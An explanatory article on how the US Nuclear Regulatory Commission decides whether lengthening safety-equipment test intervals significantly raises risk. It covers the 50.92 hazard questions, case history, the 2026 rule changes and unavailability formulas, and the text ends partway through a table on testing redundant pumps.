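# How regulators judge whether a change to safety testing or monitoring intervals significantly raises risk

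## Why safety equipment is tested at intervals, and who approves a change

A test interval is the longest time that may pass between two tests of the same safety equipment. Operators of nuclear reactors, aircraft, railways and other hazardous systems test this equipment because much of it stands idle until something goes wrong, and it can fail without anyone noticing. An operator can often lengthen the interval only after a regulator's review, or a procedure the regulator has approved, shows that the longer gap would not raise the risk of an accident too much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has an unusually detailed written procedure for making that decision.

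A standby pump should start and deliver cooling water if a reactor's normal supply fails. If its motor bearing seizes while the pump is idle, nothing changes in the control room, and the fault stays hidden until the next test or a real emergency. If the operator tests the pump every 91 days, and the test can reveal a seized bearing, the plant cannot run for more than 91 days with a failed pump that everyone believes is working.

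On average, a fault goes unnoticed for less than that maximum. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a study for the NRC, Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992) assumed a constant failure rate, so that a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests. It then lasts half the interval on average, which is about 45 days with a quarterly test and about 90 with a half-yearly one. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests therefore doubles the average time a broken pump goes unnoticed, without making the pump break more often.

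### Why operators ask for longer intervals

Operators want fewer tests partly because tests cost money. *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), a manual from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, lists reasons for changing an interval, including staff time, radiation dose to workers, wear on the equipment, errors that a test may cause, and the effect on planned shutdowns. It also lists reasons to test more often, such as a maintenance problem.

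Staff can do some tests only while the reactor is shut down, such as the test of how the emergency systems respond when the plant loses its outside power supply. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, note in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* that doing such tests less often can shorten a refueling outage. A short interval can also force an extra shutdown, for example when a test is due every 18 months but the plant could otherwise run for two years without stopping.

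Some of these reasons concern safety directly. A test can cause the kind of event the equipment exists to handle, as when a technician's slip or a faulty test device trips the reactor (shuts it down suddenly). Repeated starts also wear machinery out. Kim and colleagues say that testing may shorten the life of emergency diesel generators, which plants typically start at least once a month. Equipment may also be unable to do its job during a test, and staff may leave it in the wrong state afterwards. For example, if they close two isolation valves for a test and forget to reopen them, that one mistake disables two safeguards meant to back each other up.

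The NRC has accepted for decades that testing can do harm. Its staff screened all the testing requirements in US reactor licenses for four kinds of harm. *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues) lists these as disturbances to the running plant, unnecessary wear, unnecessary radiation exposure and unnecessary burden on staff. The agency then told every license holder, in *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), that less testing while the reactor is at power could improve safety and reduce equipment degradation. The same letter called most of that testing important and found that only a small fraction of the intervals deserved relaxation. An operator who argues that testing does harm therefore has to make the case separately for each test.

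Some items on the NRC's list don't enter a risk calculation. Radiation dose to a technician harms health but doesn't affect the chance of a reactor accident. Burden on staff is even harder to express in terms of accident risk. Kim and colleagues leave both out of their calculation and suggest weighing them alongside it.

### What the license requires

US law makes testing a condition of permission to operate a nuclear plant. The Atomic Energy Act requires an applicant for an operating license to supply technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits and required tests. These specifications become part of any license issued, according to a passage of the Act quoted in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications* (2021), a draft staff paper. The NRC's license for Omaha Public Power District, for example, requires the company to operate the facility "in accordance with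 the Technical Specifications".

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*) requires technical specifications to include, among other categories, *limiting conditions for operation* and *surveillance requirements*. Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires, such as having both standby pumps working. If the plant fails to meet one, the operator must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that assure, among other things, "that the limiting conditions for operation will be met".

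The two categories depend on each other. An operator can act on a broken pump only after finding it, so the test interval limits how long a plant can unknowingly run below its legal minimum.

Intervals run from a few hours to ten years. Nguyen and Kitzmiller give three from the specifications:

- Every 12 hours, staff verify that a water storage tank holds at least a set volume, 110,000 gallons in the example.
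- Every 18 months, they verify that the system that shuts down the reactor responds within its time limits. They do this on a staggered basis, testing redundant channels at different times instead of together.
- Every ten years, they verify that nothing blocks the nozzles that would spray water inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

It makes sense to check a tank's level more often than a dry nozzle in a closed building, because reading the level takes little effort and the tank can drain in an afternoon, while few things can change the nozzle's condition.

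The test interval is traditionally part of the license, so an operator who wants to change it must apply for a license amendment and get the NRC's approval first. In its guide to such changes, the NRC says that proposals have typically sought to test less often or to allow more time to complete a repair. Opponents may ask for a hearing, but an amendment can take effect before the hearing ends if it passes a legal test of three questions about risk.

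### How the plant estimates the risk

According to the University of Idaho, the NRC based its early requirements mainly on experience, test results and expert judgment. Since 1975 the agency and the industry have also used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur. In 1993 the Commission said it expected operators to use these models when they propose changes to technical specifications.

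A sequence starts with an initiating event, which forces the reactor to shut down, and continues through the failure of each safeguard meant to handle it. The analyst calculates the sequence's frequency by multiplying the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each safeguard is unavailable. In an invented example, the normal cooling supply fails once in ten years, the standby pump fails to start one time in a thousand, and the operators fail to bring in another source of water one time in a hundred. The sequence's frequency is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million per year.

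If a longer test interval doubles the pump's chance of failing, to two in a thousand, the frequency of the whole sequence also doubles, to two in a million per year. Multiplying in this way is safe only if the failures are independent. If one bad batch of lubricant can seize the pump and its backup together, the true figure is higher, and the model must include a separate term for that common-cause failure.

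The core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the reactor core, added up over all the sequences that end in such damage. According to the agency's glossary, under *Core damage frequency*, the number depends on how a plant operates as well as on its design, so a new test schedule can change it even when the hardware stays the same. The increase from a proposed change is written ΔCDF.

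A second measure, the large early release frequency (LERF), covers what happens after the core is damaged. It is the estimated yearly frequency of a large radioactive release before people nearby can be protected. In one worked example, Nguyen and Kitzmiller count a release as large if the containment has a hole about two inches across, enough for its whole volume of air to leak out in a day. They count it as early if it comes within 12 hours of the start of the accident and before people nearby can evacuate. Some equipment affects only LERF. For example, the airlock doors through which workers enter the containment do not prevent core damage, but they help keep radioactive material from escaping.

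An analyst can use CDF to compare the risk a test adds with the risk it removes. Kim and colleagues did this for the main steam isolation valves of boiling water reactors, which close off the pipes that carry steam out of the containment. Operators were to close and time these valves every quarter. At 91 days, hidden valve faults contributed about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year to CDF, and reactor trips caused by the tests contributed another 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. As the interval lengthens, the first figure rises and the second falls, and the two are equal at 54 days. By these figures, plants that tested more often than that, including at least one that tested every two weeks, were adding more risk than they removed.

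The paper also concludes that the interval could go from 91 to 150 days without an undue increase in risk. In its model, total risk is lowest at 54 days. Beyond that point, testing less often no longer improves safety, so the operator is asking to accept some extra risk in return for other benefits. The total would rise from 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, an increase the paper calls marginal. The risk remains very small, but it grows by 38 percent, and much of the regulator's decision is whether to judge the change by the percentage or by the absolute number.

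The 54-day estimate should not carry much weight, because it is based on three test-caused events at 30 plants in 1985. It also uses one plant's PRA to assume that relevant events happen 0.8 times a year, although the nine recorded at the 30 plants imply a rate of about 0.3. With the lower rate, the same formula gives a break-even point of roughly a month. Kim and colleagues asked for more data and advised against more than roughly doubling an interval, because staff who rarely perform a test are more likely to get it wrong.

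### Two routes to a new interval

Under the older route, the NRC judges each proposal. The operator submits its analysis with the amendment request, NRC staff review it, and the new interval, if approved, goes into the license.

Under the newer arrangement, called the surveillance frequency control program, the NRC approves a method once and the operator then applies it. A single amendment moves most of the intervals out of the technical specifications and onto a list that the operator keeps. The tests stay in the license, so the operator can change how often it tests the pump but not what the test consists of. A new paragraph in the license requires the operator to follow the NEI manual when changing an interval on the list. Existing intervals stay in force until the operator changes them through this process. According to Nguyen and Kitzmiller, these changes need no NRC review and approval.

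Exelon, the operator of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, took this step early. It applied in March 2010 and supplied further information twice that year, and the agency granted the amendment in January 2011, according to NRC's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2011).

One concern is that the company deciding whether fewer tests are safe also saves money from them. NEI responds that the method includes safeguards: numerical limits that the operator cannot set for itself, a panel of plant specialists, written records for NRC audits, and monitoring after the change. NEI also cites precedents, since the timing of containment leak tests already varied with past results. A practical argument for operator control is that an operator who finds a test failing too often can shorten its interval without waiting for an amendment. Still, the pressure is mostly toward longer intervals.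 The Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry body that drafts standard license changes, proposed widening the program in *Expand the Applicability of the Surveillance Frequency Control Program (SFCP)* (2022). The proposal's cover form listed the benefit as "Allows Less Stringent Testing".

The rules for both routes are changing. New hearing procedures apply to contested cases noticed on or after December 3, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), they generally put license amendments on a "focused" track, but amendments that rely on an approved Task Force template go on a faster "expedited" track. The industry wrote such a template for adopting the frequency control program, so a plant joining now may qualify for the expedited track. In July, Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC had also proposed a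 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing.

The NEI manual divides the operator's process into steps numbered 0 to 20. In outline they come to this:

1. The operator picks a test and proposes a new interval, normally the next one up, such as quarterly in place of monthly.
2. It checks whether an earlier promise to the NRC fixes the old interval. If so, and if it cannot change the promise, the process stops.
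3. Engineers gather the equipment's test history, the manufacturer's advice and anything else that bears on the change.
4. Analysts estimate ΔCDF and ΔLERF with the PRA. Where the model leaves the equipment out, they reason qualitatively or make a deliberately pessimistic calculation.
5. They compare the result with numerical limits, both for this change and for all interval changes together, and repeat the calculation with a higher failure rate.
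6. The plant's decision panel weighs the estimate and the engineering arguments, and approves the interval or sends it back. When the operator needs an amendment, the final decision belongs to the NRC.
7. The operator records the decision, rewrites its procedures and trains its staff.
8. It tracks how the equipment performs, and the panel restores the earlier interval if the longer one turns out to have contributed to failures.

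## The legal question the regulator must answer

An operator that wants a longer test interval written into its license must send the NRC an analysis of three questions with its request. The questions come from section 50.92(c) of the federal regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of amendment*. The NRC may find that an amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration" if running the plant under it would not:

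- significantly raise the probability or the consequences of an "accident previously evaluated",
- make a new or different kind of accident possible, or
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

A yes to any of these questions rules out the finding. The phrase "accident previously evaluated" covers only the events in the plant's final safety analysis report, according to the NRC's *Attributes of a Proposed No Significant Hazards Consideration Determination* (2001), a guidance letter to operators. In that report, the operator describes the plant and shows how it would cope with a fixed set of accidents and disturbances, including earthquakes, floods and fires. A margin of safety is the room designers leave below a limit to allow for uncertainty.

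### What the finding decides

The finding determines when a hearing must take place. The Atomic Energy Act entitles any person "whose interest may be affected" by an amendment to a hearing on request. If the NRC finds that the amendment involves no significant hazards, it can put the amendment into effect immediately, even while a request is pending. Otherwise, any requested hearing must finish first.

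Approving an amendment is a separate decision, for which the NRC needs reasonable assurance that the change will not endanger public health and safety. When the Commission adopted the three questions, it called them "merely screening devices" for the timing of a hearing. The NRC can therefore answer no to all three and still refuse the longer interval, or it can find a significant hazard, hold the hearing and then approve it.

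The timing still matters to an objector, because if the hearing comes afterwards, the plant runs on the longer interval during the dispute. That is easier to accept for a test interval than for most changes, because the operator can return to the old schedule if it loses. Under Section 50.92, the Commission is to be "particularly sensitive" to amendments with irreversible consequences, such as those allowing a significant increase in the radiation a plant emits.

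Section 50.91 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to submit its own analysis of these questions when it requests the amendment. The NRC then publishes a notice with its proposed finding, and the public can comment or ask for a hearing. In an emergency, the NRC may issue the amendment without prior notice or comment if it finds no significant hazards. It then announces the opportunity for a hearing afterwards.

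### How the three questions came about

The present arrangement dates back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the NRC let the operator of the damaged reactor vent radioactive krypton gas from the containment, and it refused to hold a hearing first because it saw no significant hazard. Steven Sholly and other objectors sued. In *Sholly v. NRC* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to a hearing before the change took effect, even if the agency had found no significant hazard. Under that ruling, a single objector with a sufficient interest could delay even a minor amendment until a hearing ended.

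Congress changed the law with Public Law 97-415, signed on January 4, 1983, to let the NRC make an amendment effective before a hearing if it found no significant hazards. According to the NRC's summary, the law also required the agency to write standards for that finding, rules on public notice and a procedure for consulting the state where the plant stands. The NRC issued interim rules in April 1983 and a final version in March 1986.

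The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had objected to the wording while it was still a proposal. According to an NRC paper on the draft rule, NRDC argued that the agency's safety evaluations held no useful information on the probability of particular accidents, did not sort accidents into types and did not specify margins of safety. In NRDC's view, reviewers would therefore have nothing to apply the three questions to, and would reason that a safe amendment posed no significant hazard. The finding about timing would then merely repeat the finding about safety, which the hearing exists to examine.

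The NRC published examples alongside the final rule of amendments likely and unlikely to involve a significant hazard. The likely list included a higher maximum reactor power and a significant relaxation of the criteria behind a plant's safety limits. The unlikely list included purely administrative changes and added restrictions, such as a stricter testing requirement. The entry on that list closest to a longer test interval covered changes that might raise risk somewhat, or reduce a margin, but whose results clearly stayed within the NRC's acceptance criteria for the affected system. An operator could therefore concede some increase in risk and still get a finding of no significant hazard.

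In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (1986), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the NRC had broken its own regulation by letting a change at the Diablo Canyon plant in California take effect before a hearing. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to pack spent fuel more densely in the plant's storage pools. The new racks stood free on the pool floor and could collide in an earthquake, which raised the possibility of a new kind of accident. A possibility is enough because the regulation's question about new accidents does not include the word "significant."

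A longer test interval rarely runs into that difficulty, because it adds no equipment and a seized pump is the same failure whether staff find it after one month or three. The argument is nearly always about the other two questions, whose answers depend on what counts as significant.

### No number for "significant"

Neither section 50.92 nor the 2001 guidance gives a figure for what counts as significant. The NRC tells operators to judge significance case by case and accepts that the judgment may have to be qualitative. It adds that a large increase might not be significant in one situation, while a relatively small one might be in another.

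Under the guidance, an increase in the probability or consequences of an accident is generally not significant if the result still meets the plant's licensing basis or the NRC's review criteria. A reduction in margin is not significant if the change neither exceeds nor alters a design or safety limit. Operators should compare the values before and after the change. They should also consider whether equipment has become more likely to malfunction, since that can raise the probability or consequences of an accident.

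The rule also does not specify whether to compare percentages or absolute numbers. In the earlier pump example, an objector can say that the frequency of the accident sequence has doubled, while the operator can say that it has risen by one in a million per year. The NRC uses numerical limits when it decides whether to approve changes to a plant's licensing basis, but those limits appear in guidance for that decision, and section 50.92 does not refer to them.

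A rule without a numerical threshold can apply to very different equipment, and operators cannot design a change to fall just below a set limit. But outsiders find the regulator's decisions hard to predict or challenge, and much depends on how well the regulator explains each one.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

Control rods absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down when they slide into the core, so a rod that sticks is a safety problem. To test for this, staff move each withdrawn rod in by at least one notch and check that it moves. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Revised Model Proposed No Significant Hazards Consideration Determination* (2010) provides a model answer to the three questions for operators who wanted to run this test every 31 days instead of every 7. The answer to all three is no. The table sorts the notice's statements.

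| Statement in the notice | Kind | Bearing on the longer interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will test the rods less often | Fact | Describes the request |
| Less testing "is not expected to have any significant impact" on whether the rods insert | Prediction | The claim on which the answer depends; no data with it |
| Two other edits only clarify existing requirements | Description | None; they concern other parts of the amendment |
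| The change involves no physical modification of the plant | Fact | Equally true of a ten-year interval |
| Equipment will function, and the plant will operate, as before | Argument | True of a working rod, but beside the point for a stuck rod that nobody has found |
| The change has no impact on the ability to prevent or mitigate an accident | Inference | Does not follow from the statements before it |
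| The change adds no new failure mechanism or cause of accidents | Argument | Sound; a stuck rod is a known failure |
| A margin of safety means confidence in the barriers that hold back radioactive material | Definition | Sets the terms of the margin question |
| The change adds no uncertainty about any safety limit | Argument | True of the limits, though staff will know less about the rods |
| The change has no impact on the structure of the barriers | Inference | True of the hardware as such; whether the rods protect it depends on the prediction above |

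None of these statements is evidence about how often control rods stick. The only facts in the notice are that staff will test the rods less often and that the hardware will stay the same, and an operator could state both about any longer test interval for any equipment. The answer also moves, within a few sentences, from expecting no *significant* impact on the rods' reliability to claiming *no* impact on their ability to stop an accident.

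If rods stick at random times and only this test reveals it, a stuck rod goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days with weekly tests and 15.5 days with tests every 31 days, more than four times as long. The risk may still be trivial if rods very rarely stick. The notice doesn't give the number of weekly tests that had ever found a stuck rod, which a reader would need to judge this.

The model answer does not explain why the change in probability is or is not significant, or compare the values before and after, although the NRC asks operators to do both in its guidance. The NRC could fairly reply that the technical case belongs in the separate model safety evaluation it had published for the same amendment in 2007. It also tells operators to keep each answer to a paragraph or two and to leave out material that only shows the amendment is acceptable. Even so, the model answer comes close to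 what NRDC had predicted, a finding about hazards that rests on a judgment of safety made elsewhere.

Even so, the finding is probably right. The notice contains no sign that rods were sticking, and a utility that adopted the change still needed the NRC's approval on the merits. But the NRC uses the notice to invite objections, and a member of the public who read only that document could not have told whether the finding was justified.

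### Changes an operator can make alone

Operators often change their plants without an amendment. Section 50.59 of the same regulations allows them to alter the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report, unless the change meets one of a list of criteria. Under two of those criteria, the operator must apply for an amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions.

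US rules state two thresholds in words. "More than minimal" determines whether the NRC must approve a change to the plant, and "significant" determines whether a requested hearing must come before that approval. A change that falls between the two requires an amendment, which the operator can start using before any hearing ends.

The lower threshold never applies to test intervals in the technical specifications. Section 50.59 covers only changes that leave the license as it is, and the technical specifications are part of the license. Changing a pump's test interval from 91 days to 92 would therefore require a license amendment, however small the effect on risk. This is one reason operators like the surveillance frequency control program. Section 50.59 does not govern the intervals in that program either, because the license prescribes the NEI manual's method for changing them.

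### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an overhaul proposed in July 2026, would add a paragraph, 50.59(e), that lets operators use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The Commission did not allow this when it last rewrote section 50.59, in 1999, though it left the possibility open.

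An operator could then point to a small ΔCDF and ΔLERF. It would also have to show that the change preserves safety margins and defense in depth (the use of several independent safeguards). The risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted that model in an earlier application. Operators could still choose to use engineering judgment instead of this new path.

The agency's reasons are that risk models have matured since 1999, that it already relies on them in other rules, and that numerical criteria would make screening more consistent and predictable. NRC and industry staff could then spend their time on changes that matter. The NRC expects the whole package, of which this is a small part, to save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

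Consistency is a gain, since two engineers can easily disagree about what "minimal" means, but the proposal would also change what gets measured. One of the existing criteria concerns the likelihood that a piece of equipment malfunctions, and the NRC would now judge that effect by the change in core damage and release frequencies. In the pump example, a modification doubles the chance that the pump fails. A reviewer who looks at the pump may well call that more than minimal, while an operator who looks at the whole plant could answer that core damage frequency rises by only one in a million per year. The operator's answer is reasonable if the model is right about the other safeguards, and the requirement to preserve defense in depth guards against the model being wrong.

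A companion change concerns calculation methods. At present, an operator generally needs an amendment to replace a method described in its safety analysis report, unless the new method gives conservative or essentially the same results, or the NRC has already approved it for that use. The NRC says this discourages operators from adopting better tools. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's program for checking models, and the operator could then change methods within that program. The surveillance frequency control program already works this way for test intervals.

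The NRC does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. In late October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule, on test data from government demonstration reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the 2025 executive order behind the overhaul. Even if the NRC adopts the new paragraph unchanged, section 50.59 will still not cover intervals in the technical specifications.

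### Faster hearings

The new hearing rule is final and applies to those intervals. The NRC expects to finish a contested hearing in under six months on the expedited track, which is for amendments based on an approved industry template, according to National Law Review. It expects the other tracks to take about 11 to 13.5 months. The control rod change came from such a template, so an operator who adopted it today could submit a prewritten answer to the three questions and have any objection heard on the expedited track.

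The NRC gave its reasons in the proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). It expects many more applications in the coming years, and Congress and the president have ordered it to decide them faster. Its old hearing milestones added up to more time than the new deadlines allow, and proceedings sometimes ran past the milestones. Template amendments also get a shorter staff review, which the agency put at seven months.

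Hearings will also begin earlier. They generally used to begin after NRC staff had finished their technical review, but now they start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for hearing. The agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the hearing will end no later than the staff's review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This puts objectors at a disadvantage, because the staff's evaluation is often the best independent account of a change, and much of the argument may now take place before it exists. New issues raised after a set date must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record.

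The rule will probably affect few interval changes. The NRC notes that objectors challenge only a small number of amendments, and that it can issue an amendment during a hearing once it has made a final finding of no significant hazards. For a typical interval change, a faster hearing therefore does not bring the new interval into force sooner, but it does shorten the time a plant may run on an interval that the hearing later rejects, which also benefits the objector.

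### The case against speeding up

The sharpest criticism of the wider program predates both rules. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing governments to fast-track nuclear projects and weaken long-established safety practice. Their main examples, both about radiation, are the assumption that every dose, however small, adds some risk of harm and the principle that operators should keep risks as low as reasonably achievable. They say policymakers are reconsidering both without well-tested replacements. They also object that the regulator is losing its independence, and they expect political pressure to skew the weighing of costs and benefits toward accepting more risk.

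Much of this does not apply to amendments. The NRC says the hearing rule leaves the standards for a license unchanged. The final version also dropped two proposals that would have burdened objectors. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have required objectors to argue the merits before the agency had accepted their objection. The proposed 50.59(e) keeps the words "more than minimal" but changes how an operator may satisfy them.

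The point about independence is harder to answer, because the people applying an undefined word like "significant" decide what it means. Guerra and Khlaaf cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that the level of risk a society accepts cannot be separated from how its members perceive and value that risk. If so, calling an increase insignificant is partly a public judgment, and hearings are one of the few places where outsiders can contest it.

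Making such judgments well also takes experienced staff. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Independent review may also narrow. In November the NRC published a rule that drops the language allowing amendments to be referred to its independent safety advisory committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular review. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17.

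## Calculating what a longer interval does to equipment reliability

The NRC's model answer on control rods gave no figure for how much less reliable the rods would become with fewer tests. Engineers can often estimate such a figure with a short formula that uses the test interval T and the standby failure rate λ, which is the rate at which idle equipment develops hidden faults. The formula gives the equipment's unavailability, the probability that it would not work if needed at a random moment.

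### One pump and a perfect test

Suppose a test has just shown that a standby pump works. If faults arise at a constant rate λ, the probability that the pump has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The probability climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, when staff find the fault and repair it. The average height of that line is half its final height:

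average unavailability ≈ λT/2

A component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour develops a hidden fault about once every 11 years. If it is tested monthly (every 730 hours), its average unavailability is 10⁻⁵ × 730 / 2, or about 0.37%. If it is tested quarterly (every 2,190 hours), the average is about 1.1%, so tripling the interval triples the unavailability. On the last day of the quarter, the unavailability reaches 2.2%, twice the average.

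The comparison is fair only if the analyst uses the same λ for both intervals. An operator applying for a longer interval often has recent test records, which may show a lower failure rate than the plant's risk model uses. If the analyst used a rate one-third as high for the new interval only, unavailability would appear to stay at 0.37%. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide to changing technical specifications, warns of this error and tells operators to use the same data for both cases. The NRC has replaced it with a later edition, *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021).

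### Time out of service for the test

If a test lasts τ hours and the pump cannot respond during that time, the pump is unavailable for τ hours in every interval, which adds a second term:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

*Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981), a study for the NRC, uses this approximation. The approximation overestimates the exact value, but by no more than 10 percent when λT and τ/T are both below 0.05.

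As the interval grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is lowest where its rate of change, λ/2 − τ/T², equals zero. Solving for T gives:

best interval = √(2τ/λ)

For λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and a four-hour test, the best interval is 894 hours, or about 37 days. At that interval, the two terms are equal, at 0.45% each. Kim and colleagues calculated the 54-day figure for steam isolation valves with an equation of the same form, in which the risk of tripping the reactor replaces the time lost to the test.

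Test downtime can change the case for a longer interval considerably. If the calculation leaves it out, moving from monthly to quarterly tests triples the pump's unavailability. If it includes four hours of downtime per test, unavailability rises by only 40%, from 0.91% to 1.28%, because the pump also spends less time under test.

An operator can claim that benefit only if the pump is unavailable during the test. Often staff or an automatic device can return it to service when an emergency begins. In that case, Lofgren and colleagues multiply τ by the probability that the attempt fails. If one attempt in ten fails, the four-hour test counts as 0.4 hours, and the best interval drops to 283 hours. Moving from monthly to quarterly tests then multiplies unavailability by about 2.7, close to the original threefold increase.

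An interval somewhat longer or shorter than the best one raises unavailability only modestly. By the formula, doubling or halving the best interval raises unavailability by 25 percent, and tripling it raises unavailability by 67 percent. This tolerance helps because λ is usually uncertain. In one example, Lofgren and colleagues assume a four-hour test and a best estimate for λ of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with a true value anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. The best interval could then be anywhere from 894 to 2,828 hours. If the operator chooses 1,633 hours, the best interval for the estimated λ, and the true value is 10⁻⁵, unavailability is still less than 20 percent above its minimum. An operator who knows λ only to within a factor of three can therefore still rule out yearly testing.

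The same study suggests that a regulator could allow a new interval if it raised the component's unavailability by no more than, say, 30 percent and an assessment found no other harm. The percentage would depend on how uncertain the data were and how important the component was. This test is easy to apply, but unless someone adjusts the percentage for each component, it treats a pump that hardly affects accident risk much like one that affects it a great deal. The NRC's present limits apply to the plant's accident frequency instead.

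### Faults from testing and aging

The formula so far assumes that testing causes no faults. Suppose a technician leaves a pump's valve closed after one test in a thousand, and nobody notices until the next test. The pump is unavailable for one interval in a thousand, which adds 0.1 percentage points to its average unavailability whether the interval is a week or a year. Less frequent testing leads to fewer mistakes, but each lasts longer, so this kind of error does not change the best interval.

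The NRC's main collection of such methods is a 1994 handbook, NUREG/CR-6141, written chiefly to help the agency's reviewers check operators' calculations. A summary of it by Samanta, Kim and colleagues, *Handbook of Methods for Risk-Based Analysis of Technical Specifications*, lists fewer valves left in the wrong position among the benefits of a longer interval. That is right if something other than the next test, such as a daily check of valve positions, reveals the mistake, because there are then fewer mistakes and each lasts about as long as before.

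Wear depends on the number of tests. Kim and colleagues model it by writing the unavailability t hours after the nth test since the last overhaul as:

q(n, t) ≈ p(n) + ∫₀ᵗ λ(n, t′) dt′

The first term, p(n), is the probability that the pump fails because of the start itself. This probability is above zero even for a new pump, and it grows with every test. The standby failure rate inside the integral has a constant part, a part that grows with the number of tests, and a part that grows with age regardless of testing.

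In this model, a longer interval leaves faults undiscovered for longer but also slows wear from testing. The simple formula includes only the first effect, so it overstates how much testing less often reduces the reliability of equipment that testing wears out, such as diesel generators. Aging, by contrast, favors a shorter interval. If a pump's failure rate λ rises fourfold as it gets older, the best interval halves.

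Other equipment benefits from exercise. A test run can lubricate a bearing or wipe oxide off electrical contacts, so NEI tells operators to limit the interval for such equipment. Regular tests also maintain the skills of the staff who perform them, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The NRC says that the failure rate of most components may rise once the interval passes a certain length, but that there are no data to show where that point lies. An analyst who keeps λ constant is assuming that the new interval stays below it. This assumption is much safer when the interval goes from one month to three months than when it goes from one month to two years.

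Samanta and colleagues consider the harm from testing negligible for a large share of tests and recommend the fuller calculation only for selected cases. That seems a reasonable way to limit the work, since the wear model requires several parameters that few plants could estimate from their own records.

### Standby faults and demand faults

A pump that fails to start may have broken weeks earlier while idle, which engineers call a standby or time-related failure, or the start itself may have broken it, which they call a demand failure. If the probability of a demand failure is p, the pump's average unavailability, leaving out test downtime, is p + λT/2, where λ is the standby failure rate and T is the test interval. Only the second term depends on the test interval, so the analyst needs to know how many of the recorded failures were of each kind.

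Suppose that monthly tests on a large group of similar pumps found 73 failures in 10,000 tests. If every fault developed in standby, λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and quarterly testing adds 0.73 percentage points to each pump's unavailability. If half of the failures were caused by starting the pump, λ is half as large, and quarterly testing adds about 0.37 points. The same test results are consistent with either estimate, and the lower one favors an operator who wants the longer interval.

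It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from time spent on standby or from being started. Kim and colleagues describe a diesel generator whose connecting rod corrodes while the engine is idle but breaks only when the engine starts and runs.

The NRC accepts two ways of separating the failures. Engineers can examine the cause of each one, or they can plot the fraction of tests failed against the test interval. If the plot is a rising straight line, its slope gives λ and its value at an interval of zero gives p. The second method needs records from equipment tested at different intervals, and a plant that has always tested its pumps monthly doesn't have them.

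When the split is unknown, NEI's manual requires analysts to treat all failures as time-related, and the NRC's guide permits the same assumption. For a given failure record, this produces the largest possible increase in failure probability from a longer interval. The operator, which has the maintenance records, has to justify any lower figure with data or engineering analysis.

Assuming that all failures are time-related is cautious only when the interval gets longer. When an operator shortens an interval, the assumption exaggerates the benefit. An analyst who counted that benefit against risk increases from other changes could understate the total.

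Some data sources give a failure probability but no rate. The analyst then has to calculate λ from that probability and the test interval in use when the failures occurred. A probability of 0.37% implies a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if the pumps were tested monthly, but only a third of that if they were tested quarterly.

### Two pumps and the timing of their tests

Plants install redundant pumps so that the failure of one doesn't disable the system. The chance that both are down is λT/2 multiplied by itself, or λ²T²/4, only if the pumps fail independently and their test dates are unrelated. Each pump is most likely to be broken just before its test, so testing both on the same day raises the chance that both are down at once.

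NEI's manual gives three formulas from NUREG/CR-6141 for the average probability that both pumps are down:

| Test schedule | Probability that both are down | As a multiple of λ²T²/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no fixed relation between the test dates | λ²T²/4 | 6 |
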